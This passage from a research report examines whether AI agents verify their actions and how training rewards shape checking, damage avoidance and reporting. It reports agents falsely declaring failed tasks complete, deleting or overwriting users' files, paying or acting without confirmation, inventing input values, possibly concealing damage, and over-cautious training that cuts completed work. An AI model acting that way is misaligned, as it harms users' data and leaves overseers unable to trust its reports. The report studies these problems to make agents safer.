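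Agents recovered from the outdated write far more often when they read it back. With complete documentation, 97 runs made the outdated write and then read it back, and 94 of them succeeded. Of the 184 runs that made the same mistake without reading back, 183 failed. However, roughly half of the 97 came from Qwen3.8-Flash, so a model that rarely checks might not recover as often if it did check.

Xu and colleagues' conclusion that experienced agents stop checking holds only for checks before a write. When only the documentation listed the fields, agents without experience searched it first in every run, but at most 6 percent of experienced agents did. Experience hardly changed how often agents read back what they had written. With incomplete documentation, the rate was 33 percent for agents without experience, 32 percent for those with current experience and 30 percent for those with outdated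 experience. Agents therefore checked failed writes no more often than successful ones, which is unsurprising when both get the same reply.

### Checking as a copied procedure

In another test, Xu and colleagues replaced the agent's own earlier task with one they had written. In one version, the history showed a correct write followed by a read that confirmed it. The other version left out the read and ended with a short message that the work was done. Each agent then faced a service that had changed.

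Agents read back what they had written in 84 percent of runs after a history that included a check, compared with 17 percent after a history without one and 30 percent after their own earlier task. Their success rates were 88, 58 and 46 percent, respectively.

The difference between 84 and 17 percent is good evidence that agents copy checking from their context like any other step. A single example was enough to make most of them do it. Leaving the step out seems to have discouraged even some agents that would otherwise have checked, since 17 percent is well below the 30 percent they managed after their own work. (Qwen3.8-Flash accounts for about a sixth of the runs, so it may have gone on checking while the others nearly stopped.)

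Copying would also help explain why the models differ so consistently, since a model that doesn't check its first task would follow its own example in the second. But copying can't explain all the results, because agents succeeded more often after the hand-written history without a check than after their own earlier task, even though they read back less. Something else in their own histories must have hurt their performance.

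Developers might therefore be able to instill the habit of checking without any training, by giving the agent one worked example that includes a read-back. The agent could also lose the habit if compaction drops the check from its history, for example by shortening "created the event, opened it and confirmed the guests" to "created the event". Xu and colleagues didn't test this, but they did find that outdated experience lowered success by 20 to 30 percentage points when agents kept it in memory files or reusable scripts, compared with 53 points when it stayed in the conversation.

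The result also matters for research on agent memory, which often uses histories written by researchers. A study whose histories included a check at the end of each task would have measured only about a fifth of the harm that outdated experience caused in this study.

### What checking costs

Xu and colleagues tried several remedies on agents with outdated experience. A model call is one request to the model for its next step.

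| Added | Success, complete documentation | Model calls | Success, incomplete documentation | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 4.0 | 23% | 4.8 |
| Version number and notice of an update | 50% | 3.9 | not tested | |
| Instruction in the system prompt to read the documentation first | 29% | 4.0 | not tested | |
| The same instruction in the user's request | 99% | 3.7 | 25% | 5.1 |
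| Instruction to read back and correct | 91% | 6.5 | 69% | 10.6 |
| Every write returns the stored object | 79% | 4.6 | not tested | |

Telling agents to read the documentation worked only when the instruction was next to the request and the documentation contained the answer. Putting the instruction in the system prompt, which holds an agent's standing instructions, made matters worse. Agents followed it in 98 percent of earlier tasks but only 4 percent of final ones. In a similar run, one agent reasoned, "I already know the format from the previous search," which may explain the drop.

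The instruction to read back worked with both kinds of documentation. Kraishan's general prompt line about checking results had no measurable effect, perhaps because it required a judgment, while the read-back instruction names a particular action. Agents usually made the outdated write first, then saw the mismatch and corrected it. With incomplete documentation, they could see that the stored value was wrong but had to find the right one by trial, so only 69 percent succeeded even though all of them read back.

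Agents with current experience needed 2.9 model calls with complete documentation and 3.1 with incomplete documentation, so the instruction more than doubled or tripled the number of calls. This overstates how many calls checking adds, because the higher figures include calls made to repair mistakes. A read-back that finds nothing wrong should add about one call, or roughly a third of the usual total, though the study didn't measure this directly.

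Having the service return the stored object with each write takes fewer calls. When nothing had changed, agents with this feature used 2.7 calls, slightly fewer than normal. They also don't have to remember to check the object. But they may still not notice an error in what the service returns. In 59 of the 77 runs that still failed, the reply showed the wrong state and the agent didn't try again.

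Agents may also skip a check when they can make only a few. Xu and colleagues describe an experiment by Nakayashiki (2026) in which agents inherited an outdated note and could make only some of six possible checks. Agents allowed two checks rarely looked at the source of the note, while those allowed four did so in 88.7 percent of cases.

### Other kinds of work

Agents check their work much more often when programming. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), Claude Code and Codex ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps where the study could follow their tool calls. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* that ten models working in a command line checked a finished solution in 99.5 percent of runs, although their basic instructions didn't ask them to. Programmers have long run tests as a matter of custom, and models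 have probably seen many examples of it.

In Luo and colleagues' study, agents' checks detected only 61 percent of wrong solutions. When a check found no error, the solution was correct only about half the time. Frequent checking is therefore weak evidence that an agent will notice a mistake.

*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in a harder setting, giving Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra control of simulated robot arms. When a task failed, Claude declared it complete 82 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra 71 percent. On tasks where the outcome was easy to see, Claude made about 70 percent of its false claims without looking again, and GPT-6 Astra about 92 percent.

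The agents may not have needed to take another look, because the harness sent new camera images after every movement. A fresh copy of GPT-6 Astra that was shown only the last images identified 70 percent of Claude's false claims and 81 percent of GPT-6 Astra's own. GPT-6 Astra could often identify failures when judging was its only job, even though it had missed them at the end of a task.

A harness can also require an agent to check its work before reporting that it has finished. In *Done Is Not Correct*, Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026) had four models design mechanical parts by writing code. Without any measuring tool, the agents declared a wrong part finished in 22 of 156 attempts. This fell to 14 when they received measurements but could finish without seeing those of their final design, and to 5 when the harness required them to see those first. The measurements were the same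 in both cases, so the drop from 14 to 5 came from the requirement.

### Damage outside the written object

In *Experience Rot*, the mistake is always in the event that the agent has just written, so the agent knows which event to open and can see there what is wrong. The missing guests are also a failure to do the task, not collateral damage. The study therefore tests whether agents check their own work, but not whether they would find harm elsewhere.

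In the shop, for instance, reading back the new address columns would not have revealed the problem with the labels. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) argues that tests based on a task's goal have the same limit, so finding damage elsewhere requires comparing the whole state.

Some coding agents use Git to inspect the project's changes after their last edit to its main files. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, found that Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code did this in 12.7 percent of runs at the lowest reasoning setting and 66.8 percent at the highest one tested. The average number of actions also rose from 31 to 54, though most of the extra actions went into exploring and reading files.

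A Git check can reveal a file the agent changed by accident, but it covers only the project's own folder. It would not have shown the missing product photos in `/mnt/media` or a label job that had not yet run.

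## Training agents to inspect the results of their actions

A developer can get an agent to read back what it wrote by giving it an instruction or a worked example, but has to do so in every harness. Training could make the model do this by default, but that depends on what the training rewards, and some common rewards discourage checking.

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task in a simulated environment, and a program or another model scores the attempt. This score is called the reward. In one widely used method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the agent attempts the same task several times, and the training software compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. It then adjusts the model's weights to make behaviour from above-average attempts more likely and behaviour from below-average attempts less likely. Developers don't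 have to specify which steps raised or lowered the reward. If every attempt earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from the comparison.

### What different rewards encourage

Suppose a developer trains the shop's agent on database migrations like the one that split the address field. The agent could learn one of three habits:

- **Stopping:** it fills the new columns and reports that it has finished.
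- **Reading back:** it also reads the new columns and corrects any mistakes in them.
- **Looking around:** it reads back, then searches for anything else that its changes have broken and repairs it.

In this made-up example, the agent fills the columns correctly in 90 percent of attempts, or 96 percent if it reads them back. In 10 percent of attempts it damages something else, whether or not the columns are right. If it checks outside the columns, it finds and repairs four-fifths of that damage, which leaves damage in 2 percent of attempts. The table shows the average reward for each habit.

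| The agent earns 1 if... | Stopping | Reading back | Looking around |
|---|---|---|---|
| the columns are right | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| the columns are right, but only 0.5 if it made any extra call | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| the columns are right and nothing else differs at the end | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| the columns are right and nothing else changed at any moment | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

If the agent is rewarded only for reaching the goal, reading back earns 0.06 more than stopping, so training should gradually encourage it. Looking around earns nothing extra, because the reward doesn't count the damage it repairs.

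Halving the reward when an agent makes extra calls makes stopping the best habit by far. A read-back would have to double the agent's success rate to make up for the lost reward, which is impossible for an agent that already succeeds more than half the time. With a smaller penalty of 0.02 per extra call, reading back would still be worthwhile, but looking around would only lower the reward.

Once the reward depends on comparing the whole database before and after the task, looking around earns about 0.08 more than reading back, because the agent loses the reward if any damage remains.

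A stricter version takes a snapshot after every call and gives no reward if any snapshot shows an unauthorized change. An agent that finds the damage afterwards has already lost the reward, so only a check made before the harmful command can help. This makes sense when damage can't be undone, but it doesn't train an agent to find damage it has already caused.

Either comparison rewards avoiding damage most. An agent that reads back its columns and never breaks anything earns 0.96 without looking at anything else. So as training makes an agent more careful, the agent gains less from looking further.

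The comparison also depends on what the snapshot includes and when the program takes it. A snapshot of the shop's database would show at once that `customers_tmp` was gone. If somebody had authorized the deletion, only a test that ran past 2 a.m. would reveal the missing labels.

### Avoiding damage, looking for it and reporting it

None of these four rewards depends on what the agent tells the user. An agent could drop a table, restore it from a backup, say nothing, and still earn the full reward for leaving the final state unchanged. Avoiding damage, looking for it and reporting it are separate behaviours, and an agent rewarded for one doesn't necessarily learn the others.

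To reward reporting, the training program has to compare the agent's message with the measured changes. It might give 1 for a run without damage, 0.3 for damage that the agent reports and 0 for damage that it doesn't report. If the reward for reported damage were as high as the reward for no damage, the agent wouldn't learn to be careful. The program also has to penalize false reports, or the agent could get the 0.3 by reporting some kind of damage after every run.

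If the reward drops to zero whenever damage occurs, an agent that causes damage receives the same reward whether its report is honest or misleading. Such a reward may make damage less frequent, but it doesn't train the agent in what to say when damage does occur.

### OpenAI's training against overwriting users' work

OpenAI found that its Codex coding models were more likely to attempt something destructive when a user's edits appeared while the models were working. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a remedy in which a simulated user made conflicting edits during reinforcement learning and the agent earned a reward for not reverting them. OpenAI also added a prompt to the Codex command-line tool that tells the model to resolve conflicting edits with the user before continuing.

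The table gives scores on OpenAI's test of whether a model preserves users' changes. The first three come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and the rest from the GPT-5.6 card. The cards describe the test slightly differently, so scores may not be strictly comparable across cards.

| Model | Avoided destructive actions | Avoided them and did the task correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | not given |
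| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | not given |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | not given |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

The rise from 0.76 to 0.88 suggests that the training worked, although the new prompt may account for part of it. Sol's lower score is harder to interpret because the table may compare a model that had an extra cautionary prompt with one that didn't. OpenAI had tested and released earlier models with such prompts but trained GPT-5.6 to work without them.

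The right-hand column matters because an agent could get a perfect avoidance score by doing nothing. If the scores are shares of runs, GPT-5.5 did the task correctly in only half of the runs in which it avoided overwriting anything.

OpenAI later trained its agents to undo their own changes after a long session while leaving the user's work alone. An agent needs to know which changes it made to do this, and also to trace damage back to its own command. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 0.18 for undoing its work perfectly and 0.53 for preserving the user's work. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.01 and 0.08, below its predecessor's 0.09 and 0.18. GPT-5.3-Codex had been trained not to revert a user's edits, but this evidently hadn't taught it to tell those edits from its own.

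OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a significant further improvement on this test. But when OpenAI had GPT-5.5 continue coding sessions from internal use, the model treated existing work as its own more often than GPT-5.4 did. The skill apparently didn't transfer completely from the test to ordinary work.

GPT-5.6 went beyond users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5, though OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) cites OpenAI's internal simulations, in which the rate of destructive actions was 0.019 percent for Sol and 0.003 percent for GPT-5.5. It also quotes OpenAI's preview card, which describes Sol as "assuming that actions are allowed unless they are explicitly and unambiguously prohibited".

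The published training doesn't address the mistake behind the home-directory deletions of July 2026. A model can learn to leave alone work that it identifies as the user's, but GPT-5.6 misidentified the folder as its own. Techzine reports that Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI considered the deletions undesirable even when a user had deliberately switched off the protections. In response, OpenAI announced new instructions and safer permissions, which can limit the harm from such a mistake but don't retrain the model.

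### EffectWorld's declared effects

Kovalenko and Redchych trained small open models in EffectWorld, a simulated office with contacts, a calendar, email and a task list. Each of its tools declares which records it reads and writes, whether it is safe to repeat, and one of four effects:

- **Pure:** it calculates something without touching any records, such as the date of next Friday.
- **Read:** it looks at records without changing them.
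- **Write:** it makes a change that the agent can correct later, such as moving a meeting.
- **Destructive:** it does something irreversible, such as deleting an event. Sending an email counts too, because nobody can make the recipients unread it.

These declarations let a program called a replay verifier check an agent's work without another model's judgment. The verifier repeats the agent's calls on a fresh copy of the starting data. To pass, the agent must have met the goal, given the required facts in its answer, and changed nothing outside the goal. It must also have read each record before changing it, obtained the user's confirmation before each destructive call, and avoided repeating any write that isn't safe to repeat.

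Kovalenko and Redchych used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce worked examples, rather than reinforcement learning. This raised the success rate of Qwen3-4B from 53 to 99 percent on familiar kinds of task and from 52 to 81 percent on a harder set that included new kinds. On the familiar tasks, the trained model made no unrelated changes and no destructive calls without confirmation, while the untrained model changed something unrelated in about 10 percent of cases and made 94 unconfirmed destructive calls in 498 tasks.

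The examples don't teach a model to reread a record after writing to it, though. Each task comes with an efficient solution and a wasteful one, and this kind of rereading is one of the wasteful habits. A program called the optimizer removes unnecessary calls from the wasteful solution. It removes a read if nothing has written to the same record since the last read, or if the result contains no information that the agent didn't already have.

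The optimizer treats a read-back that confirms a successful write as waste because it adds no new information. It would have to keep a read-back that revealed a fault, but Kovalenko and Redchych leave tool failures and timeouts to future work, so the training tasks give an agent little reason to doubt that a write worked. A model trained on the efficient solutions learns to look before it writes but not afterwards.

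Even looking before acting didn't carry over well to new tools. Kovalenko and Redchych tested the models in an online shop with 17 tools that weren't in the training data. The main trained version of Qwen3-4B completed 83 percent of the tasks, up from 74 percent before training, but it made 24 destructive calls without confirmation, up from 7. The share of tasks in which the model changed something unrelated rose from 2.2 to 7.7 percent.

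Trained models did much worse on two kinds of task. Success at changing an order's delivery address fell from 88 percent to between 38 and 45 percent, because the models often skipped the required step of reading the order first. Success on purchases fell from 75 percent to between 21 and 39 percent, because the models often paid without asking. In one example, the user complained about the wording of the agent's answer after a purchase, and the agent placed the order two more times.

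Kovalenko and Redchych think the models had learned to associate asking for confirmation with particular tool names. They wrote each tool's effect into its description and renamed the office tools in a third of the examples, but this reduced the unconfirmed calls only from 24 to 19. The same problem appeared in three other small models. All the models have at most 4 billion parameters, and larger ones may generalize better.

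### A reward that checks the whole workspace

*Learning What to Change* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) adds a full comparison of the environment to reinforcement learning. The agent is a tutor that keeps a student's course files, practice records, reminders and a profile of what the student has mastered. In one task, a student asked for help with conditional probability and a practice handout. The untrained Qwen3.8-27B wrote a good handout, but then recorded a learning event, which automatically updated the student's profile although the student had done no work.

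The untrained model's teaching passed in 169 of 180 trials, but in 77 of those the agent still failed because of unauthorized changes, skipped steps or other side effects. A judge that read only the handout would have given those 77 trials full marks.

During training, the harness took a snapshot of the whole workspace before the agent started, after every tool call and at the end. The reward was:

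```
R = (1 − C) × (0.35 T + 0.35 P + 0.30 J)

C = 1 if any snapshot shows a critical violation, otherwise 0
T = the share of the required changes that the agent made
P = the share of ordering rules that the agent followed
J = another model's rating of the teaching
```

Critical violations include changing a protected file, recording the same attempt twice and raising a student's mastery without evidence. Any one of them reduces the reward to zero, however good the lesson is. The ordering rules reward the agent for making some checks before it writes, such as reading the student's history before recording a new attempt.

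The agent attempted each task eight times, and the training software compared the attempts using GRPO. After 250 rounds on a set of 1,000 tasks, the weighted success rate on 60 separate tasks rose from 51.5 to 80.7 percent. The number of trials with a harmful side effect fell from 84 to 18 out of 180. The quality of the teaching hardly changed, so nearly all the improvement came from handling the workspace better.

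The agent learned to avoid unnecessary edits much more easily than it learned to check records before editing. On explanation tasks, where it should leave the student's profile alone, it passed 13 of 30 trials before training and all 30 after. On diagnostic tasks, where it should update the profile after checking the student's history, it passed 12 of 30 both before and after training. In one of these tasks, it correctly explained the error in a student's program but edited the profile without reading the earlier records.

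Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because GRPO gives every step in an attempt the same credit. If an attempt includes both a useful read and a bad edit, the training software lowers the chance of both. One simple pattern is enough to teach an agent not to write, but to learn when to inspect and then write, the agent has to work out which step led to the reward. The explanation is plausible, though they didn't test a version that gave each step separate credit.

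The study trained only one model this way and didn't remove parts of the reward to see which mattered. The 60 test tasks used the same tools and categories as the training tasks, so the study didn't test whether the model's restraint would carry over to different tools, where EffectWorld's models did badly. The trained model did keep its general abilities on eight outside benchmarks.

The reward also doesn't train an agent to admit its mistakes. The rating model never assesses an attempt after a critical violation, so an agent that admits the violation gets a reward of zero, just like one that hides it.

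### StateAlign's penalty for extra calls

*StateAlign* (Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to choose between acting, asking the user, looking something up, declining and stopping. The work began with the observation that a model can notice a problem and still fail to act on it. When a request left out a required value, Qwen3-8B identified the omission in its reasoning in 95 percent of responses but asked the user for the value in only 65 percent. In one case, it decided in its reasoning to ask for the user's phone number, then made a tool call with an invented one.

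For tasks that require an action, the reward for a successful attempt is:

```
reward = 0.8^(k − 1) × a × c

k = the step at which the agent carries out the requested action
a = 0.5 if the agent made any extra calls, otherwise 1
c = 1 if the agent also handled the next step correctly, otherwise 0
```

An agent that acts immediately can earn a reward of 1. If it first makes one unnecessary check in a separate step, it earns 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The factor of 0.5 doesn't apply to lookups the task requires, but the training data determines in advance which lookups are required.

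In about 12 percent of the training examples, a tool has just completed a request, and the correct response is to reply without making another call. Checking the result with another call therefore earns no reward. This is reasonable if the tool's result is true, but an agent trained this way would probably also stop after a false success message, because it has learned to treat the message as the end of the task.

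Lu and colleagues narrowed the gap between reasoning and action. Among responses that identified a missing value, the share that correctly asked for it rose from 69 to 83 percent. Part of the training compared how well the same reasoning fitted two versions of a task, such as one with the value and one without. Similar pairs that differ in whether damage occurred might teach an agent to act on damage it has noticed, but StateAlign doesn't include them.

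The trained agent also recovered better from errors that tools reported. On tasks where both versions encountered an error, its success rate was 81.5 percent, compared with 74.6 percent before training. In one example, a car wouldn't start because its doors weren't locked. The untrained model told the user and asked whether to lock them. The trained model locked them, read a second error about the brake pedal, pressed the pedal and started the car.

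The trained model's behaviour is scored as better on the benchmark, and most people would probably agree when the task is starting a car. But the user hadn't asked the model to lock the doors, and this might count as an unauthorized write in SABench. After a disk-full error, an agent trained to clear every obstacle might delete a backup, as some agents did in the database study. Training agents to recover from errors should therefore include tasks where the right response is to stop and ask.

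### Empty checks, false alarms and too much caution

A small reward for every read after a write might not teach an agent to inspect the results of its actions. The agent could earn the reward with a check that reveals nothing, such as listing a folder that would look the same whether or not the write had worked. It could also make a useful check and ignore the result, as some agents did in the calendar experiments.

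It is safer to plant faults in some tasks and reward only the outcome, so that the agent gains from a check only when the check helps it fix something. Such a check is worthwhile during training if:

```
q × s > c

q = the share of tasks with a planted fault
s = the chance that the check leads to a repair
c = the cost of the check, in units of reward
```

If a check lowers the reward by 0.02 and leads to a repair in 80 percent of the tasks that contain a fault, the developer has to plant faults in more than 2.5 percent of tasks for checking to raise the agent's expected reward. If no task contains a fault that a read-back could reveal, reading back can only lower the reward.

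The developer might plant far more faults than this, because an agent learns slowly from rare ones. But if 30 percent of writes fail during training and only 1 percent fail in real use, the agent may learn to be much too suspicious. The developer can correct this by including tasks without faults and reducing the agent's reward if it raises an alarm or refuses to finish them. Wang and colleagues did something similar with clarifying questions. They mixed incomplete requests with complete ones and penalized unnecessary questions. Success on these tasks rose from 0 to 16 of 21 trials.

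An agent can also become safer by doing less. Kovalenko and Redchych replaced a tenth of their office tasks with ones where a necessary tool was missing and the agent had to decline. On the shopping tasks, Falcon3-3B's calls per task then fell from 6.20 to 0.01. It broke none of the safety rules, but its success rate fell from 35.4 to 17.4 percent. With Qwen3-4B, however, the same change raised the number of unconfirmed destructive calls from 24 to 42.

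Another method trained Qwen3-4B on pairs of good and bad actions. The trained model made 5 unconfirmed calls in the shop, compared with 24 for a control model, but its task completion rate was 16.6 percentage points lower. In Wang and colleagues' study, success on tasks that required a simple profile or reminder update fell from 12 of 12 trials to 8 of 12. The sample is small, but the drop is consistent with the lower completion rate for Qwen3-4B. Safety scores should be reported with a measure of completed work, as in OpenAI's combined metric.

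### Inspecting things outside the task

None of this training rewards an agent for inspecting things that its task doesn't involve. OpenAI rewards an agent for leaving a user's edits alone. EffectWorld's examples teach an agent to read the record it is about to change. Wang and colleagues' reward falls to zero if the agent damages an unrelated file, but the agent earns nothing for inspecting that file. StateAlign would treat that inspection as an extra call. Hui and colleagues' edited examples come closest. They taught a small model to refresh its view after something unexpected happened, but the model was still checking on its own task.

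A developer could train the shop's agent to look further by building tasks in which a change breaks something elsewhere, then running the simulated clock long enough for the failure to occur. The agent would earn the full reward only if the address columns were right and the labels printed at two in the morning. The agent could also earn this reward by checking before it deleted the table, so some tasks should start with the table already gone, so that the agent has to find damage that has already happened.

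The hidden connections would also have to vary. If the damage were always in a scheduled job, the agent could learn to list only the scheduled jobs, which wouldn't help when the only thing that depended on a deleted table was a spreadsheet on the warehouse manager's laptop.
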